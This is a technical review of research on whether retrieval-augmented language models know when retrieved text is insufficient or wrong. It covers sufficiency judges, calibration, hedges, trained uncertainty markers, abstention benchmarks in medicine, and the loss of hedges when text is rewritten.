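*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, by Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), uses the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. The director is Bong Joon-ho, born in 1969. A search could return high scores in every one of these cases:

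- The page is about the wrong subject, such as the 1982 horror film of the same name.
- The passages name Bong as the director and mention an award in 2019, but give no birth year.
- The page gives the wrong year, say 1979. (For other questions, a page may simply be old and name a company's former chief executive.)
- The passages give 1969, but the model answers 2019, the year of the award.

The reverse also happens. The search returns nothing useful, and the model answers 1969 from what it learned in training.

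### Whether the text contains an answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. A judge can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, so text that supports a wrong answer also counts as sufficient.

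To test whether a model could judge if a text was adequate for answering a question, they labelled 115 pairs of question and text by hand, including many in which the text was closely related but inadequate. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with the labels on 93% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the true figure could be between about 87% and 97%. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer matched the labels on 81% of the pairs, but a working system has no reference answer.

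Joren and colleagues then used Gemini's judgments to sort the results of several models on three sets of questions. In one set, where each question requires combining two to four facts, the text was insufficient for 55% of questions. The stronger models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Often the model had learned the answer in training. Sometimes it guessed right on a yes-or-no question, or the text supplied a fact the model lacked and the model supplied the rest. A system that refuses whenever the text is insufficient would lose these correct answers. Combining the sufficiency judgment with the model's own confidence worked better. It raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2% to 10% for three models, though in one case it added nothing.

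Supplying documents also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is intended, since retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions. But when the documents didn't contain enough information, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

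Telling a model to abstain does not reliably make it do so. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 open models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient text. Qwen3-14B had one of the lowest rates, 40.7%, but it also refused 27.0% of the questions it had enough text to answer.

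The proposed alternative, RINSE, assesses the text before the model writes anything. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question and whether any passage offers an answer, and it uses a small language model to assess the passages as a group. On six datasets, it scored the sufficient text above an insufficient counterpart in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked directly and 74.6% for the best earlier method. It takes 36.5 milliseconds per question.

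These percentages come from pairs built from the same example. A working system never has both versions to compare and needs one threshold for all its questions, which is harder. Constructed pairs can also contain cues that reveal the label. In one dataset, counting the question's words in the passages identified the sufficient text 94.1% of the time, because the substituted passages shared fewer words with the question. On the pairs where that count was tied, RINSE was right 77.6% of the time.

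Tests of whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question can also mislabel it. Many label the text insufficient if the passage marked as the source is missing, but *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) points out that another passage may contain the answer. A system that finds that passage and answers correctly then loses marks for failing to abstain. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that most tests score one answer per question, although the documents may cover only part of the question.

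### When the text is wrong

A passage with a false answer passes any test of sufficiency. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters with missing evidence and with misleading evidence. In the missing condition, all five passages were on the subject but none contained the answer. In the misleading condition, one passage supported a wrong answer. For example, Setiawan changed the name of a song's singer in one passage from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer.

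When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions with missing evidence but 41.6% of those with misleading evidence. Of the answers based on misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were right. The models were arguably following their instructions, which were to rely only on the passages. One passage did contain an answer, and the prompt included no instruction to judge whether it was true.

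The 3% seems to conflict with the rates of 40% and above that Chen and colleagues measured. Setiawan's missing condition was probably easier to recognize because it removed every supporting passage, whereas many of Chen and colleagues' insufficient texts lacked only one of several needed facts. Setiawan also required the models to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain", which may have prompted them to consider abstaining.

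One possible safeguard is to ask the model again without documents and abstain if it confidently gives a different answer. This cut the share of misleading questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. Setiawan then tried a classifier that looks for contradictions between the passages and the model's own answer. It kept more of the correct answers but failed when the model's own answer matched the wrong answer in the passage. Both checks use the model's memory to test the documents, so they are poorly suited to documents newer than the model.

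### Why contradictory passages get similar scores

Suppose two passages about the speed of light are identical except that one gives 299,792 kilometres per second and the other 250,000. A retriever compares each passage with the question, not with the other passage. Both passages give a value for the speed of light, so both match the question well.

For a dense retriever, the similarity follows from the geometry. If the question vector $q$ and the passage vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$ all have length 1, then

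$$\left|\cos(q,d_1)-\cos(q,d_2)\right|\le\sqrt{2-2\cos(d_1,d_2)}$$

Changing one number in a long passage usually changes its vector very little. If the original and edited passages have a cosine similarity of 0.999, their retrieval scores differ by at most 0.045 for any question. Five passages with similarly high scores may therefore all give the right answer, or they may give several incompatible answers.

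*A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) tested this with 25 questions and four small collections. One collection held five clean documents. Another held the same five plus altered copies, with errors such as the wrong speed of light and an execution date for Louis XVI a week late. A language model rated, from 0 to 1, how well each answer agreed with the retrieved passages.

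| Collection | Average retrieval score | Average variance of scores | Average consistency of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.871 | 0.022 | 0.984 |
| With contradictory copies | 0.884 | 0.017 | 0.878 |

The contradictory collection had the highest retrieval scores of the four and the lowest consistency. But the differences in retrieval score are tiny, and variance is hard to interpret here because it is zero whenever the system keeps only one passage, as it often did with the clean collection. The authors work for the company whose platform they used, and the same model wrote and rated the answers. Still, the scores clearly did not reveal the contradictions. In at least four cases the final answer was right even though a retrieved passage contradicted it, so checking only the answers would also have missed the conflict.

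### What documents do to the model's confidence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found that models mostly don't become less sure when the retrieved passages contain a contradiction that the retrieval scores don't reveal. They asked four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer from retrieved passages and state their confidence. With two ordinary retrievers, the ECE averaged more than 0.4 for every model, and the average AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.68.

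They then gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two others. When the extra passages contradicted the correct one, calibration got much worse, but average confidence stayed about the same. When they were irrelevant or merely on the same subject, average confidence rose. The contradiction test was harsh, with two false passages against one true one, but a model that detected the contradiction should still have lowered its confidence.

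*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools, suggests a reason. A program that fails to run returns an error message, but a web search nearly always returns something, and the model may assume that searching has verified its answer. The effect isn't universal. In *TimeSeek*'s (2026) forecasting tests, search helped on economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful on politics and science.

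Measures that don't rely on the model's own statement have a similar weakness. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven of them on two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Some use token probabilities, and others sample ten answers and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. One of the sampling measures is roughly a count of the distinct meanings. For Mistral on PopQA, it averaged 4.18 without documents and 1.08 with a document, whether the document was relevant or irrelevant.

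They set out how uncertainty should change when a system adds a document, assuming the document is true. The table shows how the number of meanings actually changed for Llama 2 on PopQA.

| Answer after adding the document | Uncertainty should | Average before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Still right | Fall | 2.03 → 1.14 |
| Still wrong | Rise | 2.09 → 1.27 |
| Changed from wrong to right | Fall | 4.73 → 1.11 |
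| Changed from right to wrong | Rise | 2.56 → 1.41 |
| Unchanged, with an irrelevant document | Stay the same | 2.27 → 2.22 |

Uncertainty fell even when the answer stayed wrong or became wrong. An irrelevant document made little difference if the answer stayed the same, so the large overall drop from such documents in Llama 2 must have come mainly from questions where they changed the answer. Wrong answers still ended up with slightly higher uncertainty than right ones, so the measure has some value with documents. But if a developer chose a threshold without documents, nearly every answer would get through once the system had them.

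Liu and colleagues tried to improve stated confidence by training models on about 2,000 examples to judge each passage first, ignore irrelevant ones and fall back on their own knowledge when passages conflict. Averaged over the four models, ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.30 and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.73. Falling back on the model's own knowledge makes sense for encyclopedia questions, but it doesn't help with a company's private records or last week's news. On questions about invented news stories, Chen and colleagues found that four methods based on the model's generated answer could barely distinguish sufficient text from insufficient text, succeeding on 50.3% to 52.0% of pairs.

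### Checking the answer against its source

Soudani and colleagues had more success with a correction that checks whether the documents support the answer. It multiplies the original uncertainty $U$ by a factor:

$$U_{\text{new}}=(1.2-\alpha)\,U,\qquad \alpha=0.05\,E+0.05\,R_1+0.90\,R_2$$

$E$ is how closely the answers with and without documents match in meaning. $R_1$ is how well the documents support the answer given without them, and $R_2$ is how well they support the answer given with them. All three run from 0 to 1, and the factor falls from 1.2 when all three are 0 to 0.2 when all three are 1. With a small fact-checking model supplying the $R$ values, the AUROC of the count of meanings rose from 0.64 to 0.74 on Natural Questions, from 0.70 to 0.78 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.72 on PopQA. Nearly all the weight is on $R_2$, so the correction depends mostly on whether the documents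 support the final answer. The correction will therefore also make the system more confident in an error that the model has copied from a document.

A method that takes less compute is to turn the answer and the retrieved text into vectors and compute their cosine similarity. *AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) tested this as one of three signals in a system that decides whether to retrieve more text. The second signal was the model's certainty, taken from token probabilities for Qwen and from agreement among three samples for the other models. The third was the variance of the scores from a reranker, a model that rescores each passage by reading it together with the question. Each run used 200 questions. The table shows the AUROC of each signal alone.

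| Signal | Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | Claude Haiku, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| Answer-to-text similarity | 0.517 | 0.568 | 0.353 | 0.374 |
| Score variance | 0.429 | 0.550 | 0.572 | 0.594 |

Similarity was nearly useless for the two small models, and for Claude it tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Comparing the answer with only the best-matching passage, or only the top-ranked one, didn't help. Kamthan blames the difference in length, because the vector of a two-word answer has little in common with that of a hundred-word passage, whether or not the passage supports the answer.

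That explains an AUROC near 0.5, but 0.353 is too far below 0.5 to be chance with 200 questions. The grading may be responsible, because Kamthan counted an answer as right only if it matched the key exactly. "Wichita, Kansas" was marked wrong when the key had "Wichita". Claude tended to give these fuller answers, which probably resemble a long passage more closely. The similarity score would then be highest for good answers that the grader rejected. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length and grading interfere in a similar way with other confidence scores.

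*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) casts doubt on Kamthan's suggestion that similarity might work better for longer answers. On three collections of real model errors, detectors based on similarity wrongly flagged 100%, 88% and 50% of the sound answers. A fluent but false answer can differ from its source in a single name or date, which barely changes the vectors.

### A variance signal with the wrong sign

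Kamthan first subtracted the variance of the reranker scores from confidence, assuming that widely spread scores meant the search was less likely to have worked. This gave an AUROC of 0.427. Adding the variance instead gave 0.573, which fits the general finding that a search is more likely to have worked when a few passages score well above the rest.

Reversing any score turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$, so the second number is not new evidence. With 200 questions, about a third answered correctly, the standard error is around 0.04, so 0.573 could easily be chance. For Qwen, the corrected sign gave an AUROC of 0.429 on the same dataset, so it was the wrong way round.

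The formula is also flawed. Before computing the variance, the code rescales each question's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which removes the useful part, the size of the gap between them. The invented steep list from the previous section has a gap almost ten times as large as the flat one, but after rescaling their variances are 0.135 and 0.116. The signal therefore barely measures whether the reranker separated good passages from bad ones, and its poor results are only weak evidence against spread in general.

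### The likelihood of an answer given without documents

Certainty was the best signal in Kamthan's test. In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could be used to choose between an answer from retrieved documents and one from the model's memory. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most had some further training on the subject, which barely improved their answers. A stronger model had written the questions from passages in the collection, and most of the answers appeared there word for word. The confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer the model gave *without* documents.

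That score had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.81 when an answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer, and 0.55 to 0.72 when answers were graded by word overlap. Its ECE was 0.48 to 0.72, mainly because the models got only 6% to 8% of 2,860 questions right from memory, compared with 73% to 85% with retrieval. Yet the Llama model's average score was 0.65, and even among the 3% of its answers with the highest scores, only 42% were right.

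Lee and colleagues had set their criteria for success in advance, and a system that used the score to choose between the answers from memory and retrieval, or to abstain, failed to meet them. On the scientific documents, it answered 81% of the questions and got 72.5% of those right, while using retrieval for every question got 80.6% right. Memory was right and retrieval wrong on only 5 to 14 of the 2,860 questions, depending on the model, so even a perfect confidence score could have raised accuracy above that of retrieval alone by at most about half a percentage point.

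The study therefore provides little evidence about whether likelihood can catch errors in answers that *do* use documents, because it did not score those answers. Soudani and colleagues did score them, using old models. With one common retriever, a measure based on the probabilities of ten sampled answers had modest AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.68.

The two settings also differ in how often memory can make up for a failed search. When given insufficient text, the strong models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered a third or more of questions correctly, partly from memory. In Lee and colleagues' tests on one scientific and one encyclopedic collection, the Llama model answered correctly from memory on only 4% to 8% of the questions for which the search did not rank the right passage first. Lee and colleagues advise developers to measure how often one way of answering is right when the other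 is wrong before building a system to choose between them.

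## Hedges, markers and admissions of ignorance

The wording of a model's answer can also signal uncertainty. If a user asks when a bridge opened, the model might write "It probably opened in 1932", put a fixed warning tag next to the date, or reply "I don't know". "Probably" is a *hedge*, an ordinary phrase that weakens a claim. The tag is an *uncertainty marker*, which developers prompt or train a model to add to uncertain answers. Declining to answer is *abstention*.

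| Flag | How software detects it | What its absence may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | A word list, or a second model that reads the answer | The model was confident, or it just writes plainly |
| Marker | A search for one exact string | The model saw no risk, or never learned to use the tag |
| Abstention | A fixed option or field, or a second model that reads the answer | The model's confidence was above a threshold that nobody has stated |

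Hedges are the hardest of these to detect. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of confidence, and a standard list of hedging terms matched only 67.5% of the English answers. Some of the unmatched answers expressed high confidence and so needed no hedge, but a word list will also miss unusual phrasings. Using a second model to detect hedges works better. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, checked 300 of their detector's results by hand and found that it missed no hedges and that 97% of those it reported were real. It did count "often" as a hedge in a sentence about oceans that are "often more hostile" to algae, where the word probably describes frequency rather than doubt.

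### What readers take a hedge to mean

To use a hedge as a confidence score, software has to turn it into a number. One way to choose the number is to ask people what probability they think the hedge conveys. In a survey that Liu and Cohan use as a reference, the median reader took both "likely" and "probably" to mean 70%, and the middle half of readers put "probably" between 60% and 75%. "We believe" had a median of 75%, with the middle half between 65% and 85%.

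Terranova and colleagues argue that representing a hedge by a single number is misleading, because individual readers also understand it as a range. They recruited ten native speakers for each of seven languages and showed them 80 answers per language. For each answer, the readers gave a lower and an upper bound for the AI's apparent confidence that it was right. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. In English, the bounds averaged 39% and 61%.

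They then fitted a probability distribution to each phrase. If reader $i$ gave the bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$, the fitted curve is the one that maximizes

$$\sum_i \log\bigl(F(u_i)-F(l_i)\bigr)$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability the curve gives to values up to $x$. The curve therefore puts as much of its probability as it can inside the readers' ranges. For a new phrase, a program can look up the most similar phrases in the collection and average their values. In tests, this came within 7.5 percentage points of the readers' average on a typical phrase.

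Values also differed by language, with Italian and Hindi speakers giving higher values to the least confident phrases and Japanese speakers giving lower values to the most confident ones. But GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so part of the difference may come from the phrases rather than the readers. Readers probably disagree more than the data show, because Terranova and colleagues removed anyone who gave a very confident phrase a lower bound below 40% or a very doubtful one an upper bound above 60%.

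Despite this vagueness, the values readers would attach to a model's hedges were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions than the percentages the model stated. Token probabilities and agreement between samples were better calibrated than either.

### The same hedge in different tasks

A model might use hedges such as "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently. A developer could then learn what each hedge means for that model. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. Their prompt told the models to convey uncertainty with precise hedges, using at most one per sentence.

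They gave each phrase $E$ a value by averaging the model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences that contained it:

$$\mathrm{value}(E)=\frac{1}{|S_E|}\sum_{s\in S_E}\mathrm{conf}(s)$$

Here $S_E$ is the set of sentences with that phrase. They calculated $\mathrm{conf}(s)$ by applying the earlier formula for intrinsic confidence to 20 further answers, but counted each unclear case as half a contradiction. For example, with four contradictions and two unclear cases, $\mathrm{conf}(s)$ is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

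Within one dataset, a phrase's value predicted the intrinsic confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Applying a value from one dataset to another raised the error to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The table shows the values of four phrases for Qwen3-32B.

| Phrase | SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | SciQ (science exam questions) |
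|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

A model's answers are much more stable when it says "possibly" on science questions than when it says "probably" on SimpleQA. The main reason seems to be that the science questions are easier. On easy questions the model gives nearly the same answer every time, whichever hedge it uses, so every phrase gets a high value. For eight of the 13 models, the correlation between a phrase's value on a dataset and the model's accuracy on that dataset was 0.60 or more.

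Difficulty also makes the results within a dataset look better than they are. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-32B's six listed hedges all had values between 0.50 and 0.61, while sentences with the same hedge typically differed from their average by about 0.15. A developer who already knew the questions came from SimpleQA would learn little more from the hedge.

In most of the models, the difference between hedging and not hedging carries over between tasks better than the differences between individual hedges, so software should usually treat a hedge as a yes-or-no signal. Between datasets, GPT-5's rankings of its phrases had an average correlation of 0.83, but this fell to 0.33 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. The correlation fell in 11 of the 13 models, and in Gemini 3 Flash it went from 0.76 to 0.03. It rose slightly in Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.68 to 0.80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Even the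 yes-or-no signal can be wrong, as on SciQ, where GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an average confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for those with "most likely".

Liu and Cohan told each of four models that it had excellent awareness of its own confidence. Earlier work had found that this method made hedges, as people read them, match intrinsic confidence better. In all four models, the values of the different phrases moved closer together, which made the phrases harder to tell apart.

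These values measure agreement between samples, so a phrase with a value of 0.96 marks an answer the model would repeat, true or not. The method may also misjudge hedged sentences. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, and the sentence got a confidence of 1.00, although the average for "uncertain" was 0.35. None of the 20 samples lowered its score, perhaps because a sentence that expresses doubt is hard to contradict.

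### A marker trained by reward

A fixed marker needs no interpretation, because software only has to find one string. Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write `<uncertain>` whenever it was unsure of a fact. The model writes the marker next to the doubtful step in its reasoning, so a system can stop and search for evidence before the model answers.

The reward depends on whether the final answer is right and whether the marker appears anywhere in the response:

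| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, no marker | 5 |
| Right, with marker | 3.5 |
| Wrong, with marker | 0 |
| Wrong, no marker | −2 |

There is a small extra penalty for writing the marker more than twice. The order encourages the model to answer correctly first of all, and then to stay silent when it is right and warn when it is wrong. The numbers also imply a threshold. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, silence earns more on average than a warning only when

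$$5q-2(1-q)>3.5q,\quad\text{which means}\quad q>\tfrac{4}{7}\approx 0.57$$

An earlier version of the reward, with the values 5, 1, 0 and −1, puts the threshold at only 0.2. As expected, the model trained with it flagged fewer answers than the final version (40% against 57.5%) and caught fewer of its errors (61% against 76%). A developer can therefore make the marker more or less cautious by changing the rewards.

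In another evaluation of the final version, on 1,100 quiz questions kept out of training, the answers divided as follows:

| | Flagged | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 14.4% |

The model flagged 73% of its wrong answers, but also 41% of its right ones. About one in three flagged answers was right, compared with two in three unflagged answers. Used as a two-valued confidence score, the marker has a modest AUROC of 0.66. A Qwen model trained in the same way also flagged 73% of its wrong answers.

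Two of the published examples show how the marker can fail. Asked when England last won the World Cup, the model correctly answered 1966 but added the marker to a muddled remark about England not having won since. Asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, it answered golf, without a marker, when the correct answer was water polo. The marker can only reveal uncertainty in the model, and a third of the answers without a marker were wrong.

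### Why the coverage figures differ

Guo and colleagues also report that 88.2% of wrong answers led to a search in one test and that 58.7% came with a marker in another, so the two percentages measure different things.

The system that sent 88.2% of wrong answers (576 of 653) to a search combines the marker with a probe of the model's internal activations. But according to the detailed results, only about 499 of those 653 answers, or 76%, had a marker. Guo and colleagues describe the probe as deciding which flagged answers need a search, so the system should have searched for at most about 499 of the wrong answers. Either it also searched for some answers without a marker, or one of the counts is wrong.

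The 58.7% comes from several sets of factual questions, most of them harder. The detailed results show that it is a share of *all* answers, although the text calls it a share of wrong answers. Of all answers, 58.7% were wrong and flagged and 10.2% were right and flagged, for a total of 68.9% with a marker. Since the model got 71.5% of the questions wrong, it flagged about 82% of its errors.

High coverage is also easier to reach when a model flags almost all of its answers. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, the model flagged 94.6% of its answers and caught 95% of its errors, but the marker barely helped to separate wrong answers from right ones. On TriviaQA, it flagged 44% of its answers and caught 72% of its errors.

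The marker worked about as well as the trained confidence number for triggering searches, but it led to more of them. The system using the marker searched for 61.4% of the questions and got 40.9% right, while the one using the number searched for 48.1% and got 41.6% right. The number seems the better choice for deciding whether to search at all, but the marker has the advantage when the task is to identify which step is doubtful.

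### Do refusals depend on confidence?

A model that declines to answer may be unsure, or it may have learned to decline certain kinds of question. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to separate these explanations. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to four-option multiple choice and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. In the first round, each model had to pick one of the options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy, and asked the model to state its confidence in a separate call. In the second round, the models could also abstain by choosing a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

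They then modelled the chance of abstaining in the second round from the confidence $c$ in the first:

$$P(\text{abstain})=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_C\,c+\beta_D\,d),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The variable $d$ measures how hard the question is, based on the share of 20 attempts in which GPT-4o got it right. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in brackets is zero, and the value of $c$ at that point is its implicit threshold. For example, if we ignore difficulty and use the invented values $\beta_0=4$ and $\beta_C=-10$, the threshold is 0.4. The model would then abstain 88% of the time at a confidence of 0.2 and 12% at 0.6.

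Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect on abstention as alternatives such as the question's topic, its wording and how easily a search could find relevant text. Stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probability, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Refusals therefore seem to draw on the same self-assessment as the stated number, and probably share some of its errors. The models also adjusted how often they abstained when the researchers varied the confidence threshold they were told to use.

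To test for cause and effect, they changed Gemma's activations. Adding a "high confidence" direction made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they built the direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which the preference was slight. The direction may therefore contain a simple leaning towards or away from abstaining, which would change the abstention rate even if confidence in the facts played no part.

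Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. When a model almost never declines to answer, users can infer almost nothing about its confidence from its choice to answer.

### Medical questions without a right answer

Another way to test abstention is to remove the right answer and see whether the model still picks one of the other options. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (*When Confidence Fails*, 2026) did this with 500 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. They replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked each model for an answer and its confidence in that answer.

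| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong choice with high confidence (80% or so and above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the original questions, yet it abstained half as often as GPT-4o. But its average stated confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69%, and only 23% of its wrong choices came with high confidence, against 69% for GPT-4o. Tracking stated confidence as well as refusals would have caught much of GPT-5's doubt, most of which refusals alone would have missed.

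The wording of the new option makes these rates hard to interpret. Most of the altered questions still give a doctor enough information to work out the answer, but that answer is not on the list. "Insufficient information" is therefore arguably false, and a model might reject it for that reason.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used a more accurate option, "None of the other answers is correct", and told the models to choose it if it fitted best. It tested newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). On 200 MedMCQA questions, they picked a wrong option in 25% to 41% of cases, compared with 62% to 84% for the five models in the table. The two studies used different samples, prompts and models, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from the wording. On 300 questions from MedQA, which is based on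 the US medical licensing exam, the newer models picked a wrong option in 8% to 16% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did worst and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, did best.

A related test shows how easily such a benchmark can mislead. Afrasyab deleted the patient description from the questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". The models still chose a medical answer in 10% to 20% of cases on 100 MedQA questions, and in 86% to 92% on MedMCQA. But MedMCQA questions are short, and many can still be answered after the deletion, so choosing a medical answer was often reasonable.

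In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that giving medical models an explicit option to abstain made them decline more readily and more safely. This had a much larger effect than altering the question, while larger models and advanced prompting brought little improvement. The finding fits the low rates that Setiawan measured when models had to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain". A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance should give it a specific place to do so. The rates from such tests may therefore be too optimistic for ordinary conversation, where the model isn't given that option.

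### Recognizing an admission in ordinary text

In a conversation, software has to classify each reply as an admission of ignorance or not. Afrasyab took 50 medical conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message and collected replies from the four newer models. A good reply would point out the missing information, ask for it or qualify the advice. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians rated 50 of them without knowing which model wrote each one.

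The four judges accepted between 66% and 84% of those 50 replies as suitably cautious. One clinician accepted 52% and the other 70%. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The stricter clinician accepted only 74% of the 31 replies that all four judges accepted.

GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own replies, while the other judges accepted 70% of them on average. Part of that gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a lenient judge in general. Correcting for this leaves a gap of about 11 points, which could still be chance for a single model.

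The clinicians agreed with each other on only 74% of the replies, so there is no exact standard for assessing the judges. The deletions were also crude. Of the 33 prompts behind the 50 rated replies, 24 broke off mid-word, an obvious clue that something was missing, and 14 could still be answered. Even so, a developer who uses a language model to count admissions of doubt should expect it to count too many and check a sample of its decisions against those of people who know the subject.

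### How warnings get lost

Many systems pass an answer through further calls that shorten it, simplify it or put it into a house style. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied how this rewriting affects hedges. In one example, a radiology report says an enlarged space behind the breastbone may be due to a chronic lung disease, among other diagnoses. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase dropped the hedge and attributed the enlarged space to that disease.

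Five models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings, either as a paraphrase or as a newspaper report, and 800 sentences from radiology reports, either as a paraphrase or in plain language for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each original with its new version in both orders and judged which sounded more certain. The table shows how often the new version sounded more certain or less certain than the original.

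| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 (a Flash version) | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a text as to lower it. In the news versions, Claude and Gemini often opened with phrases such as "Scientists have" and used verbs such as "discovered", which present a tentative result as established. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original verbs and changed the certainty less often.

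The percentages are rough, because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. Still, the judge matched the average opinion of a group of readers better than a typical individual reader did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). Random errors by the judge would also tend to go in both directions about equally, so they are unlikely to explain why certainty rose more often than it fell. People make the same mistake. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which human writers exaggerated about 30% of scientific findings when reporting them in the media.

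Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific texts, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. Prompts designed to prevent the distortion only reduced it, and always choosing the most likely next token made it worse. A system that makes several calls should therefore detect hedges and markers in the first answer and store the result separately before another call rewrites the text.

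## Agreement between repeated calls

Asking a model the same question several times shows how stable its answer is. A system sends the question in $k$ separate calls at a temperature above zero, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how concentrated they are in one group. This requires no labelled examples or access to the model's internals, but each question takes $k$ calls instead of one.

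Suppose ten calls about a bridge's opening date give 1932 seven times, 1935 twice and 1923 once. *Agreement* is the share of the largest group, here 0.7. *Entropy* takes account of the whole split. If $p_c$ is the share of group $c$, then

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c=0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when all the answers agree and $\ln k$ when all $k$ answers differ, which is 2.30 for ten calls. Unlike agreement, entropy depends on how the answers outside the largest group are divided. Agreement is 0.7 for both a split of 7 and 3 and a split of 7, 1, 1 and 1, but entropy is 0.61 for the first and 0.94 for the second.

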